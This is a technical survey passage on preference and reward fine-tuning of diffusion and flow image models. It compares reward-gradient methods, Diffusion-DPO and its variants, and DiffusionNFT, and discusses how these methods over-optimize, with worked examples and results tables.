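In 2023, both groups compared their methods with DDPO. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that AlignProp was 25 times more data-efficient than DDPO. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82% of comparisons and its match to the prompt in 64%.

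These ratios describe early methods. Policy gradients now need less compute, for example through Flow-GRPO's shorter training schedule, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls both approaches the trailblazers of a field that now includes methods based on the denoising loss. The training reward can also rise faster than the model improves. Clark and colleagues trained one model on PickScore, a different preference model, and tested it on HPSv2. It gained 0.018 over the original, less than a quarter of the 0.077 gained by training directly on HPSv2. Some of the difference is legitimate, since the two preference models learned from different people's judgements, but much of the gain from training on a reward is specific to that reward.

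The method also excludes many useful rewards. Flow-GRPO's text-rendering reward, for example, counts wrong characters, and a count has no useful gradient. Sometimes a differentiable version exists. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and used an object detector's confidence scores to add strawberries to a fruit bowl. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes training a second network to imitate a reward that has no gradient. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes reward models that score the latent directly, so training does not have to backpropagate through the image decoder.

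### Adjoint Matching and the starting noise

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp maximize the reward and rely on early stopping or other heuristics to keep the model close to its starting point. The standard preference optimization objective instead has a definite target, the tilted distribution. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) studied how to reach that target with reward gradients. They used stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of how best to steer a random process.

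In this framework, the tuned model follows the reference model's random sampler but adds a steering term u at every step:

x_next = (reference step) + g_t · Δ · u(x_t, t)

Training looks for the steering that minimizes the average of

Σ_t ½ ‖ u(x_t, t) ‖² · Δ − r(x_0)/β

The first part, the penalty for steering, equals the KL divergence between the tuned and the reference model's trajectories from the same starting noise. It is the same sum of stepwise penalties that Fan and colleagues used in DPOK. Unlike for finished outputs, the optimum here is generally not the tilted distribution.

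The reason lies in the starting noise. For any particular x_1, the optimal outputs do follow a tilted distribution:

p*(x_0 | x_1) = p_ref(x_0 | x_1) · exp( r(x_0)/β ) / Z(x_1)

Z(x_1) is the average of exp(r/β) over the outputs that the reference model makes from x_1. It is large for starting noise that tends to lead to good images. Training cannot make such noise more common, because the sampler always draws x_1 from the same Gaussian. Averaging over all starting noise therefore gives

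p*(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) · exp( r(x_0)/β ) · ( average of 1/Z(x_1) over the noise that leads to x_0 )

The last factor should not be there. It reduces the share of good images whose starting noise was already promising.

The earlier example with images A, B and C shows how large the error can be. Their reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and β was 1. Suppose that 60% of starting noise always leads to A, while the other 40% leads to B three times out of four and to C otherwise. Steering can shift the balance between B and C, but it cannot change the output for noise that always leads to A. The penalized optimum therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19, whereas the tilted distribution gives them 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With a fully deterministic sampler, every x_1 has only one possible output, so the penalized optimum is the reference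 model.

But if the finished output is independent of the starting noise, Z(x_1) is the same for every x_1 and the unwanted factor becomes a constant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For flow matching, the standard random sampler, with g_t = √( 2t/(1 − t) ), is memoryless. Its noise is infinite at the start, which erases x_1, and falls to zero as the image becomes clean. For older diffusion models, the memoryless choice is their original random sampler. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the memoryless schedule is the only one in the family that lets users switch to any other noise level after training, including none, and still sample from the tilted distribution. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) treats the memoryless schedule as a sufficient condition and derives a version of the training loss for other schedules.

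Finding the best steering by backpropagating through the whole chain can be unstable, so Adjoint Matching turns the problem into regression. It generates a trajectory with the current model and computes the reward gradient at the finished output. It then carries this gradient back along the trajectory, one step at a time, to obtain a vector a_t for each state. Finally, it trains the velocity network to minimize

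Σ_t ‖ (2/g_t) · ( v_θ − v_ref ) + g_t · a_t ‖²

At each state, the target is the reference velocity minus ½ g_t² · a_t, a shift that moves the next state towards higher reward. The backward pass uses only the reference model's derivatives and drops the terms that involve the steering. This takes less computation, but a_t is no longer the true gradient during training. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the dropped terms average to zero at the optimum, so the solution stays the same.

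They tested the method on a text-to-image flow model with ImageReward as the reward, and gave all methods roughly the same training time. The weight λ multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β. The table lists results without added noise during generation. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, computed on features from DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

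| Method | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the larger λ, Adjoint Matching had about the same HPSv2 score as one-step DRaFT but kept more diversity. Its clearest advantage over DRaFT through all 40 steps was that its images matched the prompt better. It still lost a third of the original diversity, as expected when a strong reward tilts the distribution. Replacing the regression with ordinary backpropagation through the sampler, with the same objective and λ, gave an HPSv2 score of only 19.7. All these scores are automatic, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

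### The soft Q-function method

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, combine reward gradients with a KL penalty in a different way, which needs neither a long backward pass nor a trained value network. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The "soft" version also accounts for the KL penalty. For denoising, the optimal soft Q-function is

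Q(x_next) = β · log( average of exp( r(x_0)/β ) over the reference model's outputs from x_next )

Computing this average would require completing many images from every state. Kang and colleagues replace it with the reward of a single predicted clean image, x̂_0(x_next). Their method, SQDF, minimizes the following loss at each step:

−γ^k · r( x̂_0(x_next) ) + β · KL( p_θ(x_next | x_t) ‖ p_ref(x_next | x_t) )

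where k is the number of steps still to come. Since x_next is the network's mean plus a known amount of random noise, the reward gradient can pass straight through it to the weights. The gradient crosses only one denoising step and the prediction of the clean image.

The approximation is worst in the early steps, when the predicted image is blurry and unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Two of the method's additions address this. The discount γ, set to 0.9 for the aesthetic reward, gives early steps less weight, so the first of 50 steps receives about 0.6% of the weight of the last. A consistency model, a network that learns to jump from any noisy state to a clean image, makes better predictions than the diffusion model's own one-step estimate. The third addition, a replay buffer, stores earlier samples so that training can reuse rare and varied ones.

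Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor and, separately, on HPSv2. With the aesthetic reward, DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but their prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. DDPO never reached comparable scores and lost diversity quickly. With HPSv2 as the reward, SQDF had the best prompt alignment and diversity of all the methods at equal reward. SQDF still offered the best trade-off on most measures when KL penalties of various strengths were added to DDPO and DRaFT.

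A second experiment limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic predictor. SQDF and SEIKO, an earlier method that backpropagates through the sampler with a KL penalty, each trained a substitute for the predictor and followed the substitute's gradient. PPO with a KL penalty learned directly from the predictor's scores. SQDF and SEIKO each had two versions, which differed in how they rewarded exploration.

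| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, two versions | 7.80 and 7.49 | −1.69 and −1.08 | 0.24 and 0.32 |
| SQDF, two versions | 7.87 and 7.87 | 1.14 and 1.10 | 0.53 and 0.54 |

The gap in ImageReward, used here to measure alignment with the prompt, is far larger than the variation between the three runs of each SQDF version. It is less clear how much each addition contributes. Removing the replay buffer raised the aesthetic score in the main experiment from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered diversity only from 0.58 to 0.56. Without the discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost much more alignment and diversity. Part of SQDF's success therefore comes from limiting the reward's influence in the early steps, when the image's layout and content form.

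### Do reward gradients invite over-optimization?

Many researchers suspect that reward gradients exploit flaws in a reward model more readily than policy gradients do. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the problem to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier confidently wrong. A reward gradient points directly towards such changes, while policy-gradient training finds them only by chance. *ReDiF* (2025) explains that in policy-gradient training, the sampler's noise also smooths the reward and clipping limits each update.

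*ReDiF* also argues that, with the same random sampler, both methods estimate the same gradient on average but differ in how noisy the estimate is. If so, using the reward gradient mostly reaches the same result faster. The argument does not fully cover DRaFT and AlignProp, which normally use a deterministic sampler and so lose the smoothing that random sampling provides.

Experiments in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* partly support the adversarial explanation. DRaFT-LV raised its training reward while other scores and visual quality fell. Taking gradients from a flattened reward model, one less sensitive to small changes, improved all the measures. Sharp, exploitable directions in the reward therefore cause some of the damage, but the experiments did not test whether a policy gradient would have avoided them.

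Direct comparisons are less favourable to policy gradients than the theory suggests. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, DDPO lost diversity quickly despite reaching a lower reward than DRaFT. With limited queries, PPO's images matched their prompts about as badly as SEIKO's, even though PPO had a KL penalty, learned from the actual predictor and gained less reward. PPO's ImageReward score varied widely between the three runs, so this is only weak evidence that PPO was worse, but there is no sign that it was safer. Such comparisons also change several things at once. *ReDiF* keeps the reward, starting weights and budget equal, but its backpropagation runs use a deterministic sampler and a shortened backward pass, so those choices could explain any difference.

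Newer policy-gradient methods over-optimize too. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that human raters judged image quality to be worse than the original model's after Flow-GRPO training on either PickScore or text rendering. *GARDO* (2025) found the same loss of quality with a text-rendering reward, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found artifact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards. Flow-GRPO does not use the reward gradient, so avoiding the gradient is not enough to prevent over-optimization. Using the gradient does not make over-optimization inevitable either, since SQDF follows it and kept more alignment and diversity than DDPO. The evidence supports a narrower concern, that a method that raises the reward 25 or 200 times faster leaves much less time to notice that the images are getting worse.

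## Learning from pairs without a reward model

Policy gradients and reward gradients both need a reward model or a rule to score new images, and training can exploit errors in those scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, but its loss contains the log-likelihood log p_θ(x_0 | c), which is slow to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) replaces each log-likelihood with the network's denoising error at one random noise level.

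### From likelihoods to denoising errors

Lai and colleagues derive Diffusion-DPO from the DPO loss on finished images, which compares the winner's log-ratio, log( p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ), with the loser's. Each likelihood is a sum over every trajectory that could end in the image, but the probability of one trajectory is just a product of Gaussian steps. The method therefore applies the KL penalty to whole trajectories, which gives the same upper bound that Fan and colleagues used in DPOK. The implicit reward of an image becomes β times the log-ratio averaged over the trajectories the tuned model could have taken to reach it.

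This average is not quite the log-ratio in the DPO loss. Each trajectory's probability is the probability of the image times the probability of the route to it, so

average of log( p_θ(trajectory | c) / p_ref(trajectory | c) ) = log( p_θ(x_0 | c) / p_ref(x_0 | c) ) + KL( tuned model's routes to x_0 ‖ reference model's routes to x_0 )

The extra term is zero if both models reach the image by the same routes, and it grows as training changes the routes.

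Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so a trajectory's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its T steps. Computing all of them for two images under two models would still be slow. Jensen's inequality offers a shortcut: for a convex function such as −log sigmoid, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Diffusion-DPO uses this twice, once to move the average over trajectories outside the function and once to replace the sum over steps with T times a single random step. Training then minimizes an upper bound on the trajectory loss:

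average over trajectories and t of −log sigmoid( βT · ( winner's log-ratio at step t − loser's log-ratio at step t ) )

The bound is loose when the winner's lead over the loser differs between noise levels. If the lead is 2 at one level and −2 at another, the average lead is 0 and the loss is 0.69, but the bound is 1.13. Minimizing the bound therefore favours a model that ranks the winner higher at every noise level, which the preference data does not require.

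The trajectories still have to end in the two images from the dataset, and there is no efficient way to sample such trajectories from the model. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished images, as in ordinary diffusion training. A perfectly trained model's trajectories to those images would pass through the same noisy states. The substitution is less accurate for a model that has moved away from its pretraining, and nothing limits the error, so the final loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

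What remains is to compare two Gaussian steps with the same variance, which comes down to comparing how well the two networks predict the added noise. No further approximation is needed here. Let e_θ be the squared error of the tuned model's noise prediction, and e_ref that of the reference model. The loss for a pair is

L_Diff-DPO = −log sigmoid( −β′ · [ ( e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w) ) − ( e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l) ) ] )

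where β′ combines β, T and a weight for the noise level. Many implementations make β′ constant, which changes the emphasis on different noise levels. An update takes four network evaluations, one for each image under each model. Four accurate likelihoods would take at least 400.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

The usual training data is Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of people's choices between generated images for the same prompt. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Diffusion-DPO with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 using automatic scores. Diffusion-DPO's image had the higher PickScore for 76% of prompts, the higher HPSv2 score for 70% and the higher ImageReward score for 64%. It had the higher CLIP score, which measures only how well the image matches the prompt, for 58%.

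Fu and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, which has no loser term, and repeated the comparison on SDXL, a larger and better model.

| Model | SD 1.5: HPSv2 | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: HPSv2 | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the weaker model, SD 1.5, much more than Diffusion-DPO did, but made the stronger one, SDXL, slightly worse. A likely reason is that the winning images are better than what SD 1.5 usually produces but not better than what SDXL produces. Imitating them then helps only SD 1.5, whereas SDXL can still learn from a comparison which of two mediocre images is worse.

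### D3PO, Diffusion-KTO and Flow-DPO

D3PO derives a similar loss by treating denoising as a sequence of decisions, as DDPO does. It assigns each denoising step a value and applies the DPO comparison to these values. At the optimum, a step's value equals β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the tuned and reference models.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diffusion-KTO, which trains on individual images that people liked or disliked, so it does not need pairs. Websites already collect this kind of feedback in large amounts. The method raises the implicit reward of liked images above a reference point and lowers that of disliked images below it. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model has already moved from the reference model. A sigmoid limits the influence of images already far above or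 below that point. The sigmoid's shape comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people are cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses, and it worked better than the purely cautious and purely risk-seeking alternatives.

This was tested on Pick-a-Pic v2 by labelling an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. People preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of the released Diffusion-DPO model. Diffusion-KTO's images also scored higher on ImageReward for 78% of prompts, but on HPSv2 for only 52%. Discarding the pairing therefore did little or no harm, even though comparing images in pairs controls for the prompt.

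Flow-DPO, first developed for video models, uses the error of the velocity prediction instead of the noise prediction. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which applies it to colorizing old photographs, gives the strength as β_t = β(1 − t)². The noise estimate is x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ, so an error in the velocity produces an error (1 − t) times as large in the noise. Because the losses use squared errors, the factor (1 − t)² makes the velocity loss equivalent to the noise loss. A constant β puts more weight on the noisiest states.

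### The loss fixes only the gap

All the pairwise losses above depend on the difference between two changes in error, but they don't limit either change by itself. Suppose both models start with an error of 0.10 on the winner and on the loser, and β′ is 10. The last three rows of the table show different results of training.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Change in winner minus change in loser | Loss |
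|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Winner improves | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| Loser gets worse | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| Both get worse | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the loss has fallen by almost half, but the model denoises the winner worse than it did before training. Denoising error is a proxy for negative log-likelihood, so the winner has probably become less likely, as can also happen when a language model is trained with DPO. The loss does not distinguish this outcome from one in which the model denoises the winner better. The worse outcome is also easier to reach, because the winner's error can fall by at most 0.10, while the loser's can rise without limit.

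The two errors tend to rise together because the two images share a network and often look alike. At high noise levels, a noisy winner and a noisy loser are almost the same input, so the network has to give nearly the same prediction v for both. If the correct predictions are a for the winner and b for the loser, the loss depends on

‖v − a‖² − ‖v − b‖² = −2 v · (a − b) + constant

This expression has no minimum, because it keeps falling as v moves in the direction from b to a, even past a. In one dimension, with a = 1 and b = 0, a prediction of 1 matches the winner exactly and gives a difference of −1. A prediction of 3 lowers the difference to −5, although the winner's error rises from 0 to 4. The sigmoid shrinks the gradient as the difference falls, but never to zero.

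When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the gap between winners and losers widened as intended, but the errors on both rose. Over longer training, HPSv2 and PickScore improved at first and then levelled off or declined, and the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. *PrefPI* (2026) describes the same weakness in the loss for a policy that generates trajectories, and caps the loser's contribution.

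A short calculation shows when the winner gets worse. Let G_w and G_l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. A small training step of size η changes the winner's error by about

−η · ( ‖G_w‖² − G_w · G_l )

so the error rises whenever G_w · G_l exceeds ‖G_w‖². For instance, if G_w has length 1, G_l has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, then G_w · G_l is 1.5 and the winner gets worse. Multiplying the loser's gradient by two thirds or less prevents this.

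Fu and colleagues' fix, Diffusion-SDPO, calculates this limit at every step. Calculating it exactly increased training time by 72%, so they estimate it from gradients at the network's output, which adds almost no time. A safety margin then reduces the loser's share further. On SD 1.5, the method raised Diffusion-DPO's HPSv2 score from 0.274 to 0.283 and its ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62.

These scores are almost the same as those from supervised fine-tuning. On SD 1.5, the safety margin allowed the loser only a tenth of its estimated limit, so most of the gain may come from learning less from the losers. On SDXL, the margin allowed the loser 40% of the limit, and Diffusion-SDPO scored 0.294 on HPSv2 and 1.03 on ImageReward, clearly better than supervised fine-tuning. The losers do seem to provide useful information there, but the gain over plain Diffusion-DPO was small.

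Another fix gives each image its own target. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) defines an image's implicit reward as how much better the tuned model denoises it than the reference model does. The paper's method, Diffusion LAIR, adds a penalty on the square of this reward. In the example above, many combinations of errors produce the same gap of 0.08, but the penalty is smallest when the winner's error falls by 0.04 and the loser's rises by 0.04. The method also learns from all the images for a prompt at once, in proportion to their scores. Those scores come from a reward model, so LAIR loses DPO's original advantage of not needing one.

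### Off-support drift

If the winner and the loser both become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that these can be outputs the reference model would almost never produce. They call this manifold drift and regard it as a root cause of over-optimization.

The tilted distribution gives no probability to outputs the reference model cannot produce. Ideal preference optimization therefore only redistributes probability within the reference model's support, the set of outputs it can already produce.

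Han and colleagues then assume that natural images lie close to a curved surface in the space of all possible outputs. A latent made of random numbers almost never produces something that looks like an image. During pretraining, the model learns to map noise onto this surface. They prove that a perfectly trained flow model would reproduce the data distribution exactly, so all its outputs would lie on the surface.

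Fine-tuning, however, changes the probabilities of finished images only indirectly, by changing the velocities so that the same starting noise ends up at a different point. Part of that displacement may run along the surface, towards other realistic images, and part may be perpendicular to it. Han and colleagues prove that if the perpendicular part is not zero to first order, every sufficiently small gradient step takes the output off the surface. The surface's curvature cannot compensate, because its departure from the flat tangent plane shrinks with the square of the step, while the perpendicular part shrinks only in proportion to the step. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, a movement of 0.01 along the surface departs from the tangent plane by only about 0.00005.

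Finally, they attribute the perpendicular push to the loser term. Training on winners alone pulls the model towards points on the surface. Subtracting the loser's error rewards any prediction that is wrong for the loser, whether or not it leads to a realistic image. The same happens in the one-dimensional example above, where nothing stops the prediction at the winner's correct value.

The theorem covers only part of this argument. It gives a sufficient condition for leaving the surface under any loss, including supervised fine-tuning. It does not show that Flow-DPO meets this condition at every step, or more often than other methods do. The explanation of the loser term's role is informal, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

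A strict support is also an idealization. A smooth velocity field spreads Gaussian noise over the whole space, so a real flow model gives almost every output some tiny probability. In practice, leaving the support means producing outputs that were extremely rare under the reference model, and the tilted distribution allows this. In the earlier visual glitch example, one mistaken reward made a very rare output dominate the tilted distribution at a small β. So even a perfect optimizer can move far from the reference model's usual outputs if the preferences contain errors.

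### Testing the argument with ThermoDPO

Han and colleagues' repair, ThermoDPO, adds the winner's own error to the loss. Leaving out the weights for different noise levels, the loss is

τ · log( 1 + exp( (Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ ) + exp( ℓ_w/τ ) )

where Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in the winner's and loser's errors relative to the reference model, ℓ_w is the winner's current error and τ is a temperature. Without the last term, this is a rescaled Flow-DPO loss. The last term grows when the model denoises the winner worse. With τ = 0.1, the outcome in which both errors rise to 0.12 and 0.20 changes the loss from 0.155 to 0.156, so it no longer counts as progress. If the winner's error falls to 0.02 instead, the loss falls to 0.098. At very low temperatures, ThermoDPO usually reduces to training on the winners alone.

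Han and colleagues measured drift directly in a toy experiment. They trained a small flow model to generate points on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip between them as the dispreferred one. A point counted as on the surface if it was within 0.15 of it vertically. The overall score is the average of the share of points on the surface and the share that are both on the surface and in a preferred region. The table includes the best of the four Flow-DPO settings they tried, β = 100.

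| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 0.858 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 0.629 |
| Flow-DPO with KL penalty, β = 1 | 51.7% | 87.4% | 0.666 |
| Diffusion-SDPO, β = 1 | 66.1% | 21.6% | 0.215 |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.899 |

At β = 1, Flow-DPO moved nearly all the points above or below the preferred regions and none onto the surface. A large β prevents this because a small gap then satisfies the loss, but the model also learns less of the preference. Diffusion-SDPO still drifted badly at β = 1, so limiting the loser's effect on the winner's error was not enough to keep the outputs on the surface.

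Training on winners alone scored 0.858, achieving most of ThermoDPO's improvement over Flow-DPO. This supports the claim that the loser term causes the drift, and it means that ThermoDPO's remaining use of the loser improves the score only slightly.

Han and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs of images in which the preferred image rendered the requested text more accurately. Nothing else in the picture affected the preference, so a badly drawn image with correct lettering could be preferred. The training objective did not include the other three measures in the table. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are models of human preferences.

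| Method | Text rendering | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Flow-DPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

At a guidance strength of 4.5, ThermoDPO improved text rendering by 47.5% and the average of the four measures by 16.0%, the best average in the table. Flow-DPO with a KL penalty rendered text more accurately, and training on winners alone did better on all three measures outside the training objective, so ThermoDPO's advantage comes from balancing text accuracy with the other measures. That advantage depends on the guidance strength. At 2.0, ThermoDPO's average gain was 4.7%, compared with 6.9% for training on winners alone. In a human comparison on 30 prompts, ThermoDPO was competitive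 in text accuracy and generally won on visual quality.

Flow-DPO damaged the image model, lowering its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.46. This drop is consistent with the drift explanation, but unlike in the toy experiment, nobody can measure how far the images are from the surface of natural images. The model may instead have become worse at following prompts while still producing realistic images.

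### Other explanations for the damage

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, attribute the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. They show that, in an idealized setting with many samples from the reference model, Diffusion-DPO minimizes the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalizes the model for missing anything in the target distribution. If people like both photographs and paintings, a model with limited capacity may cover both by producing something in between. The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ target), mainly penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the target, so the model can concentrate on one good kind of image. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also minimizes the reverse divergence.

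Their method, DMPO, applies the reverse divergence to pairs. If u is the quantity inside Diffusion-DPO's outer sigmoid, the new loss is

sigmoid(u) · log( sigmoid(u)/(1 − α) ) + sigmoid(−u) · log( sigmoid(−u)/α )

with a small constant α. Its minimum is at u = log( (1 − α)/α ), or about 4.6 for α = 0.01. Unlike the original loss, it stops widening the gap at a definite point. It still does not control the winner's error, and Fu and colleagues found that this error drifted upwards under DMPO as well. Adding their limit on the loser's gradient improved DMPO's images in 69% of automatic comparisons.

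The two groups disagree about how well DMPO works. Li, Xu and colleagues report that it had the best PickScore in every test. In Fu and colleagues' reimplementation, it beat the original SD 1.5 in 67% of comparisons on average, about as often as Diffusion-DPO did. The reimplementation may have missed important details. But if the winner's error rises under both divergences, the direction of the divergence cannot be the main cause of that failure.

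The Bradley–Terry model may also be part of the problem, because it gives each image a single score and so cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead treats training as a game in which the model is trained to produce images that are preferred to its own. At equilibrium, no competing model has a higher win rate after accounting for the KL penalty. In each round the current model generates pairs, a preference judge picks the winners, and the next model trains on them while staying close to both the current model and the original reference.

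Hu and colleagues report better results than earlier preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. But the loss they use in practice is again −log sigmoid of a gap between winner and loser, so it does not prevent both from getting worse. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, their method uses new pairs in every round. This could explain part of its advantage, since collecting new images also helped DPO in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

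*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the training data. Both images in a typical pair come from a generative model, and the winner is labelled only as better than the loser, so it may also have distorted details or unnatural colours. Chen and colleagues instead use professional photographs as winners. To make each loser, they find the most prominent part of the photograph and have an older image model repaint it, usually with visible flaws. The two images therefore differ only in the repainted part.

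Real photographs differ from what the model normally generates, which can make DPO unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model to generate images closer to the photographs before applying Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. With 512 constructed pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium reached automatic scores comparable to those of models trained on human preference labels. The models also learn from real images during that initial training, so it is hard to tell how much the pairs contributed.

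This approach deliberately moves the model away from its usual outputs. Han and colleagues treat such a move as a danger, though they accept that it can help a weak model. The two findings are compatible if the harm comes from producing unrealistic images rather than from producing images the reference model could not. A strong KL penalty cannot make that distinction, because it discourages moves towards better photographs as well as towards artifacts.

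## Reinforcement learning through the denoising loss

Policy gradient methods train the model on its own images, but they need a random sampler and a record of its denoising steps. Diffusion-DPO needs neither, but it usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. A fourth approach scores new images from the current model, adds noise to them and trains the network to denoise them. The scores determine what this training reinforces.

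### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest version multiplies each image's denoising loss by a positive weight, for example

average of exp( r(c, x_0)/β ) · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖²

If the images come from the reference model, a model that fully minimizes this loss learns exactly the tilted distribution. Doubling an image's weight has the same effect as including it twice in the training data.

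Real training uses a finite number of images, and the results are weaker. DDPO and Flow-GRPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression. One limitation, according to Zheng and colleagues, is that the loss doesn't penalize bad images. Every weight is positive, so the model imitates even the worst image a little. The weights can also be almost equal. At β = 1, an image with a reward of 0.6 counts only 11% more than one with a reward of 0.5, so the model mostly relearns what it already does. A smaller β spreads the weights further apart, but the model then learns from very few images.

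Training on good images alone does not solve this. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of their method that learns from bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Han and colleagues got much better results from training only on winners, but their winners came from a fixed dataset. The difference may arise because a model that repeatedly trains on its own images can amplify their flaws.

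### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, short for Diffusion Negative-aware FineTuning, learns from good and bad images at once. A sampling model with velocity v_old generates a group of images for each prompt. The method converts each image's reward R into a number between 0 and 1:

q = ½ + ½ · clip( (R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1 )

where Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all rewards. An average image gets q = 0.5, and one that beats the average by half of Z gets 0.75.

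The method treats q as the probability that an image belongs to a positive set rather than a negative one, so an image with q = 0.75 counts three quarters towards the positive set and one quarter towards the negative set. This splits the sampling model's distribution into a positive part, proportional to q · p_old, and a negative part, proportional to (1 − q) · p_old. The positive part has a higher average q than the sampling model unless all images have the same q. For two equally likely images with q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the average q is 0.5 under the sampling model and 0.68 under the positive part.

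Each part has its own ideal velocity, v⁺ or v⁻. The best prediction for a noisy state is an average over all the images that could have produced it. If a is the positive share of those images, then

v_old = a · v⁺ + (1 − a) · v⁻

Rearranging this gives

Δ = a · ( v⁺ − v_old ) = (1 − a) · ( v_old − v⁻ )

The direction away from the bad images is therefore the same as the direction towards the good ones, and both kinds of image help to estimate it. For example, if v⁺ = 1, v⁻ = 0 and a = 0.25 at some state, then v_old is 0.25 and both expressions give Δ ≈ 0.19.

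Training separate networks for v⁺ and v⁻ would be expensive. DiffusionNFT instead defines both in terms of the one network in training, v_θ:

v⁺_θ = (1 − κ) · v_old + κ · v_θ

v⁻_θ = (1 + κ) · v_old − κ · v_θ

Whenever v_θ moves away from v_old, the implicit positive velocity moves the same way and the implicit negative velocity moves the opposite way. The constant κ controls how far they move. Training minimizes the average of

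q · ‖ v⁺_θ − (ε − x_0) ‖² + (1 − q) · ‖ v⁻_θ − (ε − x_0) ‖²

Good images mainly train the implicit positive velocity, and bad images mainly train the implicit negative velocity. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is minimized at v_θ = v_old + (2/κ) · Δ. In the example, κ = 1 gives a velocity of 0.625, which is between the old velocity of 0.25 and the positive velocity of 1.

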